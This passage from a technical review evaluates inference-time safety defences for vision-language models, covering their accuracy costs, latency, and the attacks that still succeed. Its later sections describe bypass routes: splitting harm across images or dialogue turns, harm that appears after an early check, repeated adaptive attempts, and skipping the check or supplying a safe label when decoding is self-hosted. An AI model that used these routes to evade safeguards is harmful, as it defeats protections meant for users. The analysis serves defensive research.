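| SafeSteer, Qwen2.5-VL | 57.5 | 52.2 |
| SafeSteer, Qwen3-VL | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| SafeDecoding, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 29.1 | 28.1 |
| SafeDecoding, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 33.6 | 31.8 |

With 218 questions, the standard error of a score can be as large as 3.4 points, so most of these drops could be chance. Still, two of the three models lost about a tenth of their scores with SafeSteer, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it doesn't compromise performance on harmless tasks. The re-ranking is a likely cause. Since applying it to more tokens added little safety, limiting it to the opening words might preserve quality with little loss of safety.

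Re-ranking can't give the model new knowledge, so something else must explain Qwen3-VL's gain of 9.4 points. Its undefended score is suspiciously low, almost 11 points below that of the older Qwen2.5-VL. The tests stopped every answer at 128 tokens, so a model that explains at length before answering might never reach its conclusion. Zeng and colleagues describe SafeSteer's output as more concise in their case study. Shorter answers would fit within the limit more often, and the gain might then disappear if the limit were raised. Fewer refusals could also have raised the score.

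MM-Vet is also a poor test for SafeSteer in particular. SafeSteer's probe was trained to classify 200 MM-Vet questions as harmless, and those questions make up more than 90% of the set later used to measure SafeSteer's helpfulness. On unfamiliar questions, the probe might flag more harmless inputs. SafeSteer would then apply its steering vector to them, so the loss of quality could be larger.

Ghosal and colleagues compare Immune's MM-Vet scores and attack success rates with those of AdaShield and CoCA. They conclude that Immune preserves the model's original abilities, and that existing defences make models overly cautious. But MM-Vet's ordinary questions are not a demanding test of caution. On MOSSBench, Liu and colleagues' version of Immune, which differs from the published method, increased refusals for three of four models. For Idefics, refusals rose from 18% to 30%. CoCA may also make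 responses somewhat worse, because it amplifies any change in style that the safety prompt causes.

SafeCoDe should do little damage to a long answer because it adjusts only about five tokens. Liu and colleagues tested it on MM-Vet and three other general benchmarks, which cover university-level questions, instruction following and visual mathematics. They report that the defended LLaVA-1.6 scored close to the undefended model, and slightly lower in some cases.

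### CASA's answers to ordinary questions

Kumar and colleagues tested CASA on 100 random text questions from a public instruction dataset that covers code, logic, mathematics and rewriting. Claude 3.7 compared each defended model's answers with those of the undefended model for completeness, accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness. CASA did better than ordinary fine-tuning and Circuit Breaker on three of these five criteria when ties counted in a model's favour.

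A panel of 13 trained linguists also compared CASA's answers with the undefended model's, with two judgments per comparison. They favoured CASA for clarity and usefulness. On the other three qualities, they either had no preference or chose CASA more often. Kumar and colleagues report that CASA's answers were significantly more likely to be "equal or superior" on every quality (p < 0.0001 for each).

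That test is easier to pass than it sounds, because ties count in CASA's favour. If CASA won 45 of 200 judgments, tied 90 and lost 65, then 135 judgments (67.5%) would count as "equal or superior", even though it lost more often than it won. If the test compares this share with 50%, as binomial tests commonly do, that result would be highly significant. Counting only wins and losses would show whether CASA's answers were better. The raters also disagreed fairly often, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55 for these judgments.

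The results suggest that CASA did not greatly worsen ordinary text answers. But Kumar and colleagues don't specify whether the model had the safety prompt in these tests. The claimed 97% reduction in attacks holds only with that prompt, so an operator needs to know how much CASA and the prompt together reduce helpfulness.

#### Does text training improve sight?

CASA's scores on MME, the benchmark of perception and cognition, rose sharply after training on text alone:

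| Model | Perception, 3B | Cognition, 3B | Perception, 7B | Cognition, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1,097 | 381 | 1,287 | 414 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 1,435 | 469 | 1,391 | 614 |
| Circuit Breaker | 658 | 508 | 1,211 | 405 |
| CASA | 1,621 | 531 | 1,652 | 653 |

After training on 16,000 text examples, the small model scored higher on MME perception than the undefended model of more than twice its size. A change in how the model phrases its answers is a more likely explanation than better vision. MME asks two yes-or-no questions about each image. The score for each of the ten perception subtasks is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both answers correct. An automatic scorer may count a chatty reply without a clear "yes" or "no" as wrong.

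A modest number of such replies could produce the whole gain. Suppose a model knows the answer to 87% of the questions, and its errors are independent. Its perception score is then

$$10 \times (87 + 0.87^2 \times 100) \approx 1{,}627$$

If the scorer can't parse 24% of the model's replies, only 66% count as correct, and the score falls to about 1,098. The scores before and after this drop almost exactly match those of CASA and the undefended model, even though the example assumes no difference in the two models' visual ability.

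The sample answers that Kumar and colleagues print fit this explanation. The undefended model begins its replies with conversational phrases like "Well, first of all", while CASA's replies are direct and in a written style, which it could have learned from Alpaca's examples. Ordinary safety fine-tuning also raised all four scores. It accounts for about two thirds of CASA's gain in perception on the 3B model but under a third on the 7B model, so the label or the attention module may also have influenced how the model answers.

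Circuit Breaker's perception score of 658 on the 3B model also suggests a problem with the replies, because random guessing would score about 750. A model that always answered "yes" would score 500. Unreadable replies, refusals or a strong bias towards one answer could each produce such a low score even if the model could still interpret the images well.

Kumar and colleagues don't compare their baseline with the results in Qwen's own technical report. If Qwen's developers obtained much higher scores from the same undefended models, that would suggest the gain comes from the test setup rather than improved ability. Comparing the logits of "yes" and "no" directly for every model would also remove the effect of phrasing. Until someone runs these checks, the MME results are good evidence that a model with CASA still answers most ordinary questions about pictures, but not that CASA improves its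 vision.

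## What does it cost in time and computing?

Most decoding defences made answers take 5% to 50% longer in their designers' own tests. CASA should add much less, but Kumar and colleagues published no timings. Users notice the delay as a longer wait before the first word or slower writing after it. Operators may also have to pay for extra memory and one-off training.

### A simple cost model

The time for a whole answer is roughly

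$$T = P + n\,d$$

where $P$ is the time for prompt processing, $n$ the number of output tokens and $d$ the time per token. With 0.3 seconds of prompt processing, 20 milliseconds a token and 300 tokens, an answer takes 6.3 seconds.

Writing is slower than processing the prompt because each new token needs its own pass through the model, and in each pass the graphics processor (GPU) has to read all the model's weights from memory. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight takes up 14 gigabytes. A data-centre GPU such as Nvidia's A800 reads about 2 terabytes a second, so each token takes at least 7 milliseconds.

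CASA writes one label token before the answer, which adds 0.02 seconds. SafeCoDe also runs the model on a noised image for about five tokens, so it has to process the prompt a second time and run five more passes, which adds 0.4 seconds. CoCA needs logits with and without its safety rule at every token. If the GPU computes them one after the other, the total time doubles.

The table applies the model to eight designs, with all the work done in sequence.

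| Design | Extra work | First word after | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 0.32 s | 6.30 s |
| CASA | One label token | 0.34 s | 6.32 s |
| SafeSteer | One extra pass for each of five tokens | 0.34 s | 6.40 s |
| SafeDecoding | Second copy of the model for two tokens | 0.64 s | 6.64 s |
| Safety Reminder | One extra pass every 16 tokens | 0.32 s | 6.66 s |
| SafeCoDe, no judge | Noised image for five tokens | 0.64 s | 6.70 s |
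| SafeProbing | Prompt processing by the checking copy, then one pass at 20% of tokens | 0.32 s | 7.80 s |
| Immune | 8 ms of scoring per token | 0.33 s | 8.70 s |
| CoCA | Second run throughout | 0.64 s | 12.60 s |

A judge delays the first word by the full length of its own call. If the call takes 3.3 seconds, SafeCoDe's first word would arrive after about 4 seconds instead of 0.64. The wait for the first word would be about 12 times as long as with no defence, although the whole answer would take only 1.6 times as long.

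For defences that check the answer as it grows, the table's figures are based on users seeing each word as soon as it is generated. Holding the text back in blocks of 16 tokens would delay the first words by at least 0.3 seconds.

TrajGuard monitors hidden states that the model has already computed, so the monitoring should add very little computation. The step that needs much more is running a language model to read the text after an alarm. Judging by the false-alarm figures, this step probably runs for roughly 18% of harmless prompts. If each reading took a second, the average harmless answer would take about 0.2 seconds longer.

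### How refusals change the average

A refusal is usually much shorter than an answer. At 20 tokens it takes 0.7 seconds in the example, or 0.72 with CASA's label. Suppose that a share $h$ of requests is harmful, that the undefended model would answer them all at full length, and that CASA refuses them all. The average time is then

$$6.32\,(1-h) + 0.72\,h = 6.32 - 5.6\,h$$

CASA would save time overall if more than about 0.4% of requests were harmful. A defence that made every reply 10% slower would save time only if more than about 10% of requests were harmful. The saving is smaller if the undefended model already refuses many of the harmful requests.

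When speed is measured in seconds per request, a test set in which half the requests are harmful can therefore make a defence look faster than it would be in ordinary use. Measuring tokens per second can make it look slower. In the example, the model writes a 300-token answer at 48 tokens a second but a 20-token refusal at only 29, because processing the prompt takes up more of the total time. If a defence turned half of the answers into refusals without slowing the writing of any token, the average of these rates would still fall by 20%.

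### What the researchers measured

| Defence | Model | Measurement | Time relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSteer | Qwen2.5-VL | 97.89 → 92.97 tokens/s | 1.05 |
| Safety Reminder | LLaVA-1.5 | 62.74 → 55.93 tokens/s | 1.12 |
| Safety Reminder | MiniGPT-v2 | 103.27 → 93.98 tokens/s | 1.10 |
| Safety Reminder | Qwen2-VL | 104.49 → 95.29 tokens/s | 1.10 |
| SafeProbing, 5% of tokens | Qwen2.5-7B (text) | 0.64 s added | 1.12 |
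| SafeProbing, 20% of tokens | Qwen2.5-7B (text) | 2.58 s added | 1.48 |
| SafeCoDe's judge, MSSBench | Qwen3-VL-32B | 23.77 → 27.43 s | 1.15 |
| SafeCoDe's judge, MOSSBench | Qwen3-VL-32B | 13.82 → 17.15 s | 1.24 |

Ghosal and colleagues measured a 40% slowdown for Immune on LLaVA-1.5. This is consistent with the 8 milliseconds assumed above, which is how long an A800 needs to read the weights of an 8-billion-parameter reward model once. To be that fast, the system would have to score all ten candidates in one pass and reuse its computations from earlier tokens.

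#### SafeCoDe

In their discussion of limitations, Liu and colleagues describe the 1.15 to 1.24 as SafeCoDe's slowdown compared with generation alone. But their baseline already includes contrastive decoding, so the figures measure only the time the judge adds and leave out the pass over the noised image.

If the model processes the noised image for only five tokens, the extra time missing from the timings is probably small. If it processes the noised image for the whole answer, with the two passes run one after the other, SafeCoDe would take 2.3 to 2.5 times as long as the undefended model. Timing the undefended model would settle this. It is also unclear whether the time listed for the verdict call includes writing the image's caption.

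The percentages look modest partly because the 32-billion-parameter model is slow. A GPT-4o verdict takes 3.3 to 3.7 seconds whichever model writes the answer, so it would add more than 50% to the 6.3-second answer in the example. Smaller judges are faster. On MOSSBench, Qwen3-VL-32B took 2.40 seconds to judge its own input, and the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter judge took 0.96 seconds. The 3-billion-parameter judge was 2.4 seconds faster than GPT-4o, but it lowered accuracy on MSSBench by about four percentage points.

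#### The Safety Reminder

Tang and colleagues attribute their slowdown of about 10% to checking the hidden state every 16 tokens. Judging by their speeds, each check takes as long as writing about 1.5 tokens on MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen2-VL, and about 2 on LLaVA-1.5. Applying a linear classifier to a hidden state the model has already computed would take almost no time, so the system probably runs an extra pass at each check, perhaps to process the reminder provisionally. Pausing and restarting generation could also explain some of the delay.

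The mix of requests may explain why LLaVA-1.5 slowed down most. Tang and colleagues timed 200 harmless and 200 harmful requests from VLSafe, a set whose harmful content is in the text. Without the defence, 76% of VLSafe's attacks succeeded against LLaVA-1.5, compared with 4% with it, so the defence probably replaced many long answers with short refusals. Only about 2% of the attacks succeeded against the other two models, even without the defence.

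#### SafeProbing

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* reports timings on JustEval, a set of 800 varied text instructions. Running time rises almost linearly with the number of checks, from 1.12 times the undefended time with checks at 5% of tokens to 1.24 at 10%, 1.36 at 15% and 1.48 at 20%. Each check therefore takes about as long as writing 2.4 tokens. Checks at 5% of tokens stopped nearly as many attacks as checks at 20%, so the lower rate looks like the better choice for most operators.

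These timings may not carry over to prompts with pictures, and the SafeProbing image tests include no timings. An efficient version would store the checking model's work on the prompt and process only the new tokens and the disclaimer at each check. Reprocessing the whole conversation every time would add another 0.3 seconds per check in the example, or 18 seconds over 60 checks, and the answer would take almost four times as long.

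### How SafeSteer scores several candidates at a 5% loss

SafeSteer passes each candidate token through the model before choosing one. With ten candidates, Zeng and colleagues measured an increase from 10.2 to 10.8 milliseconds per token, or about 6%.

This is mainly because the GPU can process all ten candidates together. Reading the weights takes most of the time, and the GPU reads them once per pass, whether the pass covers one token or ten. The candidates also share the key-value cache, which stores results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every step.

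A careful implementation can avoid even the extra pass. Processing "Sorry" as a candidate produces both the hidden state that the probe scores and the logits for the token after "Sorry". If SafeSteer then chooses "Sorry", it can reuse those logits for the next step. The paper doesn't specify whether the code does this.

Without reuse, each re-ranked token needs two passes, so the added time depends on how many tokens SafeSteer re-ranks. In a 128-token answer, the longest that the tests allow, re-ranking five tokens would add 3.9% to the writing time, seven would add 5.5%, and 20 would add 15.6%. Zeng and colleagues don't report how many tokens SafeSteer re-ranked in the timed run. Their figure fits re-ranking about seven tokens without reuse, or many more with it.

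In a 300-token answer, the loss falls to about 2% if SafeSteer re-ranks only seven tokens. If it re-ranks every token, the loss stays near 5% or rises as the answer gets longer, because each candidate has to attend to more text. That rise would not show up under the 128-token limit.

### CASA's pass over the prompt

CASA's attention module runs only once, but Kumar and colleagues warn that it could become a bottleneck as prompts get longer, because it processes every token.

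The cost should be small. For each prompt token, the module multiplies the hidden state by two matrices, one for keys and one for values. The 3-billion-parameter model's hidden states have 2,048 entries. If the matrices are square, they contain $2 \times 2048^2$, or about 8.4 million, weights, which is under 0.3% of the model. The module would then add about a millisecond to 0.3 seconds of prompt processing. (Square matrices fit the published totals of 27 and 58 million trainable parameters.)

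CASA's share of prompt processing should fall as prompts get longer. The module compares each prompt token with one short stored sentence, so its work grows in proportion to the prompt's length, whereas the model's own attention compares prompt tokens with one another, which takes work that grows with the square of the length.

Prompt caching may be more of a problem. Many servers store the key-value cache for a system prompt or earlier turns so that they don't have to process that text again. CASA's module needs the final hidden state of every prompt token, which that cache doesn't contain. An operator would have to store those states too, or reprocess the cached text.

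### Memory and training

Immune needs the most extra memory. Its reward model takes up about 16 gigabytes, in addition to 14 for LLaVA-1.5, so a GPU with 24 gigabytes could hold either model but not both. SafeProbing needs much less because its checking copy reuses the original weights and adds only a low-rank adapter. For Qwen2.5-7B, the adapter's roughly 5 million parameters take up about 10 megabytes.

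A second run also needs its own key-value cache. For 1,000 tokens, that takes about 0.5 gigabytes in LLaVA-1.5 and 0.06 gigabytes in Qwen2.5-VL, which stores far fewer keys and values per token. CoCA keeps the second cache for the whole answer, while SafeCoDe can discard it after about five tokens. SafeSteer's candidates can share one cache, but a simple implementation that copied it for each of ten candidates would use about 5 gigabytes on LLaVA-1.5.

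Training costs are modest for all of these methods. CoCA needs no training, and Immune can use an existing reward model.

| Defence | What the training changes | Data | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSteer | A probe with five values | 400 prompts | 0.03 hours on one A800 |
| Safety Reminder | Four prompt vectors and a detector | Batches of 4 examples | 16,000 updates |
| SafeProbing | An adapter for the checking copy | About 1,000 examples | One A6000 |
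| SafeCoDe, small judge only | An adapter with 30 million parameters | Labels derived from MM-SafetyBench | About 5 hours on one A6000 |
| CASA | Adapters and the attention module | About 16,000 pairs | Four A100s |

SafeSteer's 0.03 hours is just under two minutes. Fitting five values takes a fraction of a second, so nearly all of that time must go on running the 400 prompts through the model.

Kumar and colleagues give no training time for CASA, but it can be roughly estimated. If the training pairs average 300 tokens, one pass over the data covers 4.8 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass takes about $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations for the 7-billion-parameter model. Four A100s working at 40% of their peak speed would finish in about seven minutes. Real runs are often several times slower, but one pass should still take less than an hour.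 Collecting the data and repeating the safety tests whenever the underlying model changes are likely to take an operator more time and effort than the training.

### Why a busy server may be slower

A GPU that serves one user spends most of its time reading weights, so it has spare capacity for arithmetic. SafeSteer uses that capacity to score its candidates, which adds almost no time. A commercial server uses the same capacity to answer many users at once, so the defence has to compete with other requests for it.

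An A800 can perform about 312 trillion operations a second, so when a pass includes more than about 156 tokens, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. One user with ten candidates is far below that threshold. With 64 users and ten candidates each, a pass includes 640 tokens and takes about four times as long as one without the defence. If SafeSteer re-ranked only the first five tokens of each 300-token answer, and users started at different times, the average pass would include about 74 tokens and be hardly any slower than one without the defence. Re-ranking only the opening would therefore help much more on a busy server than in the published test, which Zeng and colleagues ran on a single GPU.

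CoCA's cost also depends on how busy the GPU is. On an idle GPU, its two runs can share each pass, so an answer might take little longer than usual instead of twice as long. On a full server, the second run takes up a place that another user could have had, so the server could handle only about half as many people. Immune's reward model needs memory as well as computation.

Methods that intervene at every token may also interfere with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. If a defence re-ranks the candidates at each step, it will reject more of the drafted tokens, which reduces the speedup. CASA avoids this problem because it decodes normally after the label.

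### Who can install these defences

The company that runs a model can use any of these methods, but its customers usually receive only text, sometimes with the probabilities of the few most likely tokens.

| Method | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| CASA | Weights that the operator can fine-tune, and hidden states for the whole prompt |
| CoCA, Immune, SafeCoDe | Logits at each step, and control over which token comes next |
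| SafeDecoding | The same, plus a fine-tuned copy of the model |
| SafeSteer, TrajGuard | Hidden states during generation |
| Safety Reminder | Hidden states, and a way to insert vectors that aren't words |
| SafeProbing | The probability of a chosen continuation at any point in the answer |

Some services let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen words by a fixed amount. A customer could use this to imitate SafeCoDe's response to a verdict, but not its contrast between two images, which requires the full set of logits for both. Liu and colleagues name GPT-4 and Gemini as models that SafeCoDe can't currently protect. GPT-4o can still serve as its judge, because a verdict is only a word of text, but the operator must then send each user's question and picture to another company.

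## Which inputs still get through?

Situational harm is the largest measured gap. With SafeCoDe, Qwen3-VL-32B refused or gave a warning in only 37% of MSSBench's dangerous chat scenes, and the other three models did worse. Harmful answers also get through when the model has little safety training, or when a request splits the harm across several pictures or turns. Researchers know less about harm that starts late in an answer, and about attackers who understand the defence.

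### Danger that only the scene reveals

Two parts of SafeCoDe could detect a dangerous scene: the contrast between the real picture and a noised one, and the judge's verdict. Liu and colleagues removed each in turn. The table shows the share of MSSBench's dangerous scenes in which the model refused or warned.

| Model and setting | Undefended | Contrast only | Verdict only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
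| LLaVA-1.6-7B, chat | 2.5% | 19.2% | 32.4% | 30.1% |
| Idefics-9B, chat | 5.5% | 18.8% | 18.2% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, chat | 7.3% | 9.5% | 12.2% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, chat | 12.8% | 37.3% | 28.3% | 37.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, physical tasks | 1.1% | 27.5% | 56.7% | 72.2% |
| Idefics-9B, physical tasks | 2.9% | 20.6% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, physical tasks | 14.5% | 29.1% | 43.4% | 47.8% |
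| Qwen3-VL-32B, physical tasks | 11.1% | 12.2% | 23.3% | 35.6% |

Adding the verdict to the contrast gained 19 to 45 percentage points on physical tasks, depending on the model. In chat, it gained 4 to 13 points for three models and nothing for Qwen3-VL-32B. Yet the verdict alone more than doubled the share of dangers that Qwen3-VL-32B handled correctly in chat, so the verdict and the contrast probably catch many of the same scenes. For Idefics, the verdict's 13-point gain in chat came with a 7-point loss in safe scenes.

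The physical-task figures are based on many scenes but few distinct tasks. *Multimodal Situational Safety* built its 380 dangerous scenes from 38 household tasks, such as heating something in a microwave with a knife inside. Each task appears with several wordings and pictures, so a model that recognises one hazard can score many times.

A correct verdict from the judge often doesn't change the model's answer. GPT-4o judged 73% of MSSBench's requests correctly. To reach that score, it must have flagged at least about 46% of the dangerous scenes, even if it was right about every safe one. With GPT-4o as its judge, Qwen3-VL-32B handled at most 37% of dangerous scenes correctly. If both tests used a similar mix of scenes, Qwen3-VL-32B mishandled at least a fifth of the dangerous scenes that GPT-4o flagged.

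The size of the adjustment is a likely reason some inputs still get through. Liu and colleagues added 1.0 to the logits of refusal words after an unsafe verdict, which multiplies their odds by about 2.7. This would raise the probability of "Sorry" from 20% to 40%, but from 1% to only 2.7%. In situational harm, the written question is innocent, so refusal words often start with a low probability. A larger boost would turn more correct verdicts into refusals, but also more of the judge's false alarms. SafeCoDe also promotes only refusal phrases, although the natural reply to someone who wants to go running beside a cliff is a warning.

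Part of the failure happens earlier, when the model reads the picture. Liu and colleagues note that models did better on MSSBench when given accurate captions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest commercial model in the benchmark's original 2024 tests, handled only 43.5% of the dangerous situations in chat and 13.4% of the physical ones.

The judge's score on MSSBench may also somewhat overstate its performance. The judge's instructions contain five worked examples, and one of them, a question about running faster along a cliff edge, is nearly identical to the benchmark's standard illustration. That one case hardly affects the total, but the other examples follow the same pattern of a short question paired with a revealing scene.

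#### How serious are the misses?

A missed danger on MSSBench is often less serious than a successful jailbreak. Of the 1,200 chat items, 268 concern offensive behaviour, such as disturbing other people or breaching a religious custom, and 236 concern damage to property, for example from swinging a baseball bat inside a shop. Another 508 concern physical harm, where a missing warning could matter a great deal. SafeCoDe's published results don't separate these categories. If half of the items in each category are dangerous scenes, physical harm could account for between under a tenth and about two thirds of the dangers that Qwen3-VL-32B missed.

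Failure rates also depend on how a test is scored. LLaVA-1.6 with SafeCoDe gave unsafe responses 1.5% of the time on MSTS, another test suite in which the harm is clear only from the picture and text together. The same defended model failed in 70% of dangerous chat scenes on MSSBench. MSTS counts only unsafe responses as failures, so a vague or confused reply can pass. Liu and colleagues mention that some models are "safe by accident" on it because they misunderstand the input. To pass MSSBench, a model must notice the danger and respond to it.

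A defence can catch more dangerous scenes by making a model more cautious in every scene. *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model with AdaShield handled 77% of dangerous chat scenes correctly but only 33% of safe ones. It was cautious in the other 67% of safe scenes, only 10 points below its rate in dangerous ones. With EchoSafe, the memory-based defence that the paper introduces, the model was cautious in 59% of dangerous scenes and 38% of safe ones, a difference of about 21 points. EchoSafe therefore distinguishes the two better, but a user in an ordinary setting would still have more than a one in three chance of an unhelpful reply.

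Kumar and colleagues deliberately limit CASA to explicitly malicious requests and leave requests that become harmful through context for later work. The stored sentence that guides CASA's attention module describes a malicious query embedded in the question, the audio or the image. The cliff example contains no such query. CASA would probably label most requests like it safe and answer them, but Kumar and colleagues report no test on MSSBench.

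### Harm divided between pictures or turns

Attacks that use two images are harder to stop. Liu and colleagues tested SafeCoDe on MIS, a benchmark that pairs each question with two images, and showed the judge both. On the hard set, attack success fell from 88% to 59% for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 80% to 56% for LLaVA-1.6. On MIS-real, it fell from 81% to 48% and from 74% to 45% for the same models. These are large improvements, but about half of the attacks still worked. Liu and colleagues note that they didn't design SafeCoDe for multiple images and suggest combining it with training on such cases.

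A conversation can divide the harm over time. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MTMCS-Bench*, a project with the same first author as SafeCoDe, built 12,032 three-turn dialogues from MSSBench's pictures. They come in two types:

- In an escalation, the user begins with harmless questions and reveals a harmful aim in the third turn.
- In a context switch, the user states a harmful aim at the start and then asks questions that would be harmless from anyone else.

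Each dangerous dialogue has a safe version that differs in one turn. In one escalating dialogue about people standing near a cliff edge, the last question is either about which rock might give way or about what safety equipment hikers need there. A model that refuses whenever a cliff appears will fail the safe version.

Liu, Kim and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that they tended either to miss gradual risks or to refuse harmless dialogues. Five existing guardrails fixed only some of these failures. These results cover models up to late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

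The papers on CASA, SafeCoDe and SafeSteer report only single-turn tests, so we can only infer how the methods would handle multi-turn attacks. CASA's attention module processes every token of the prompt, which would normally include the earlier turns. It might therefore catch a context switch, because the harmful aim is still stated plainly in the prompt, but it might also keep refusing after the user has moved to an unrelated subject. An escalation is harder for it to catch because no single turn has to look malicious. SafeCoDe's judge takes one user prompt, one image and one caption, so it would assess only the last question unless an operator put the whole conversation in the prompt field.

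### Models with little safety training

SafeSteer left 23.4% of FigStep's attacks working on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 1.8% on Qwen2.5-VL. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that SafeSteer relies on the shortlist containing a safe word and on the model's own safety on text inputs, and a weak model may lack both.

The SafeSteer paper doesn't connect these limits to the FigStep result, but its ablation on plain-text questions supports the link. Using the probe without the vector, SafeSteer reduced harmful answers from 11.0% to 1.2% on Qwen2.5-VL, but on LLaVA-1.5 the rate went from 21.1% to 22.0%. The full method reduced it only to 18.3%. LLaVA-1.5 was giving harmful answers even to plainly worded questions, so it had little safe behaviour to transfer to pictures.

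One explanation is that refusal words are missing from the shortlist. Another is that LLaVA-1.5's hidden states may not separate refusals from harmful answers as well as Qwen's do. The plots that motivated SafeSteer cover only the two Qwen models. Counting how often a refusal word reached the shortlist would help distinguish between these explanations. If refusal words are usually missing, a longer shortlist would include more of them, but the probe could also pick more unlikely words in ordinary answers, because SafeSteer ignores the model's own probabilities when choosing from the list.

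Immune's separate reward model avoids part of this problem, but Immune still depends on the base model for candidates.

This failure is less common in newer models. With SafeSteer, Qwen3-VL answered only 0.6% of FigStep's questions. But Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when nobody intends it. A company that fine-tunes a safe model on its own data could therefore weaken its safety, and a defence that relies on that safety would become less effective. The company would need to rerun the safety tests on the fine-tuned model with the defence switched on.

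### Harm that begins after the check

CASA makes its safety decision before the answer starts, and SafeCoDe adjusts only the first five tokens, or the first two on Idefics. Neither can therefore stop an answer that becomes harmful later.

One of the two text jailbreaks that Kumar and colleagues used puts the harmful part of the reply after an acceptable part. CASA, used without the safety prompt, failed on none of the questions with this jailbreak. It classifies the request, which was openly harmful, and then refuses to answer at all, so it doesn't matter where in the reply the harm would appear. The difficult case is a request that looks harmless but leads to a harmful passage later. None of the papers on CASA, SafeCoDe and SafeSteer measures how often that happens.

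SafeSteer's tests could hardly have detected harm that appears late in a long answer, because they cut every answer off at 128 tokens, roughly six sentences. If each sentence had a 1% chance of introducing something harmful, a six-sentence answer would contain harm about 6% of the time and a 30-sentence answer about 26%. The real risk probably varies from sentence to sentence, but a test that stops after six can't measure it in the other 24. Re-ranking for longer may not help, because Zeng and colleagues found that harmful and harmless outputs became harder to tell apart as answers went on.

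#### Models that reason first

Multimodal reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so an early judgment has more time to lose its effect. *Teach to Reason Safely* reports that these models are more prone to harmful output, for two main reasons. Their attention drifts away from the picture, so they miss risks that depend on picture and text together. Their reasoning can also start badly, or drop safety considerations as it continues.

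Conditional decoding may work differently on reasoning models because their output starts with a chain of reasoning rather than the answer. SafeCoDe's five adjusted tokens would fall at the start of that chain, where the model is more likely to be restating the task than refusing it. CASA's label would come before the whole chain. It held up against supplied openings of up to 12 tokens, but a chain of reasoning can run to thousands. The models in the CASA, SafeCoDe and SafeSteer experiments all answer without such a chain, so none of this has been tested directly.

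*Think in Safety* (2025), however, found that a long thought process made models safer in some scenarios, and that training on safety-oriented reasoning improved their resistance to jailbreaks. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) argues that intervening in a few early reasoning steps can restore safety. If this holds for multimodal models in general, an early check may be enough, provided it acts on reasoning steps and not just on a few tokens.

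An operator who doubts this could make the model produce a second label between its reasoning and its answer. By then the model has described the picture and worked out what the user seems to want, so the second label could be based on more evidence than the first. This would require one extra token and another run of the attention module.

### Video and other languages

Qwen2.5-Omni accepts video, but Kumar and colleagues tested CASA on it only with text, images and audio. The SafeCoDe and SafeSteer experiments use still images. CASA worked on images and audio after training on text alone, which is a reason to expect some transfer to video, since all these inputs reach the same language model.

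The main reason to doubt that these defences would work on video is its length. If a clip supplies 60 frames of 100 tokens each, a single harmful frame makes up about 1.7% of the prompt. Attention can in principle pick out a part that small, but CASA did worse on images that combined a picture with drawn text than on either alone, which may mean that extra content dilutes its score. A video can also be harmful because of the order of events, even if no single frame looks dangerous. SafeCoDe would need a noised copy of every frame and a caption that describes the action.

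Language is a more immediate gap, because all of these models can already read and write other languages besides English. MSTS exists in ten other languages, and models gave more unsafe responses in them than in English. Liu and colleagues used only the English version for SafeCoDe. SafeCoDe's list of refusal phrases is also in English, so if the model replies in Spanish, an unsafe verdict boosts English words that the model was unlikely to use. The boost could switch the reply to English or have no effect.

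CASA's label means the same thing in any language, but its training questions came from English-language sets, and its attention module may score a translated request differently from the original.

### Attackers who know the defence

The papers on CASA, SafeCoDe and SafeSteer report no test against an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and designs inputs to defeat it. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge the same gap for Immune. Kumar and colleagues concede that more sophisticated attacks could be harder for CASA to stop. Failure rates near zero were therefore measured against attackers unaware of the defence.

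An attacker can also keep trying. If each new version of a request had an independent 2% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

Real attempts at the same request are not independent, because a detector that flags one version will probably flag most of the others. The true figure could therefore be far lower. It could also be higher, because an attacker learns from every reply. When a CASA model returns its standard apology, it in effect reveals its label, which the attacker can use to choose the next attempt. Limiting repeated refusals per account would slow this down on a hosted service, but it would not affect someone who has a copy of the system and can practise in private.

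Such an attacker would have to cause one wrong label in CASA, and mainly to fool the judge in SafeCoDe. SafeSteer's probe depends on only four directions in the hidden state, so changes in any other direction don't affect its score. Immune may hold up better because it scores the answer, which is harder to disguise than a request, but this would have to be confirmed by experiment.

In a convincing experiment, researchers would give the attackers the weights, code and settings, and let them develop inputs against the complete system. The researchers would report the success rate by number of attempts, to show whether a rate of 1% rises with more attempts. They would also need to measure refusals of harmless requests at the same settings, because a system could resist almost any attack by refusing nearly everything.

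### When the user controls the decoding

Conditional decoding protects a service in which the operator runs the model and users only send requests. Anyone who runs the model themselves can leave out the check. For SafeCoDe, SafeSteer, Immune and CoCA, doing so restores the original model exactly, because none of these methods changes its weights.

CASA is partly different because fine-tuning has also changed the model. Someone who ran its weights without the attention module would probably have something close to the label-only version, which failed to refuse 62% of the spelled-out audio attacks. They could also write the safe label themselves and let the model continue from there. Ordinary safety training can also be undone by further fine-tuning, but that takes data and a training run, while skipping a decoding step takes a small change to the code.

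CASA's answer depends on its label only if the model produces the label before the first word of the reply. These conditions may not hold on a hosted service that lets customers write the opening of the reply. Kumar and colleagues tested prefilled openings made of ordinary words, but not openings in which the customer supplies the label. An operator who offers this feature would have to remove label tokens from everything the customer sends, have the model produce its own label straight after the request, and only then add the customer's opening words.

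## How does it compare with safety prompts and outside filters?

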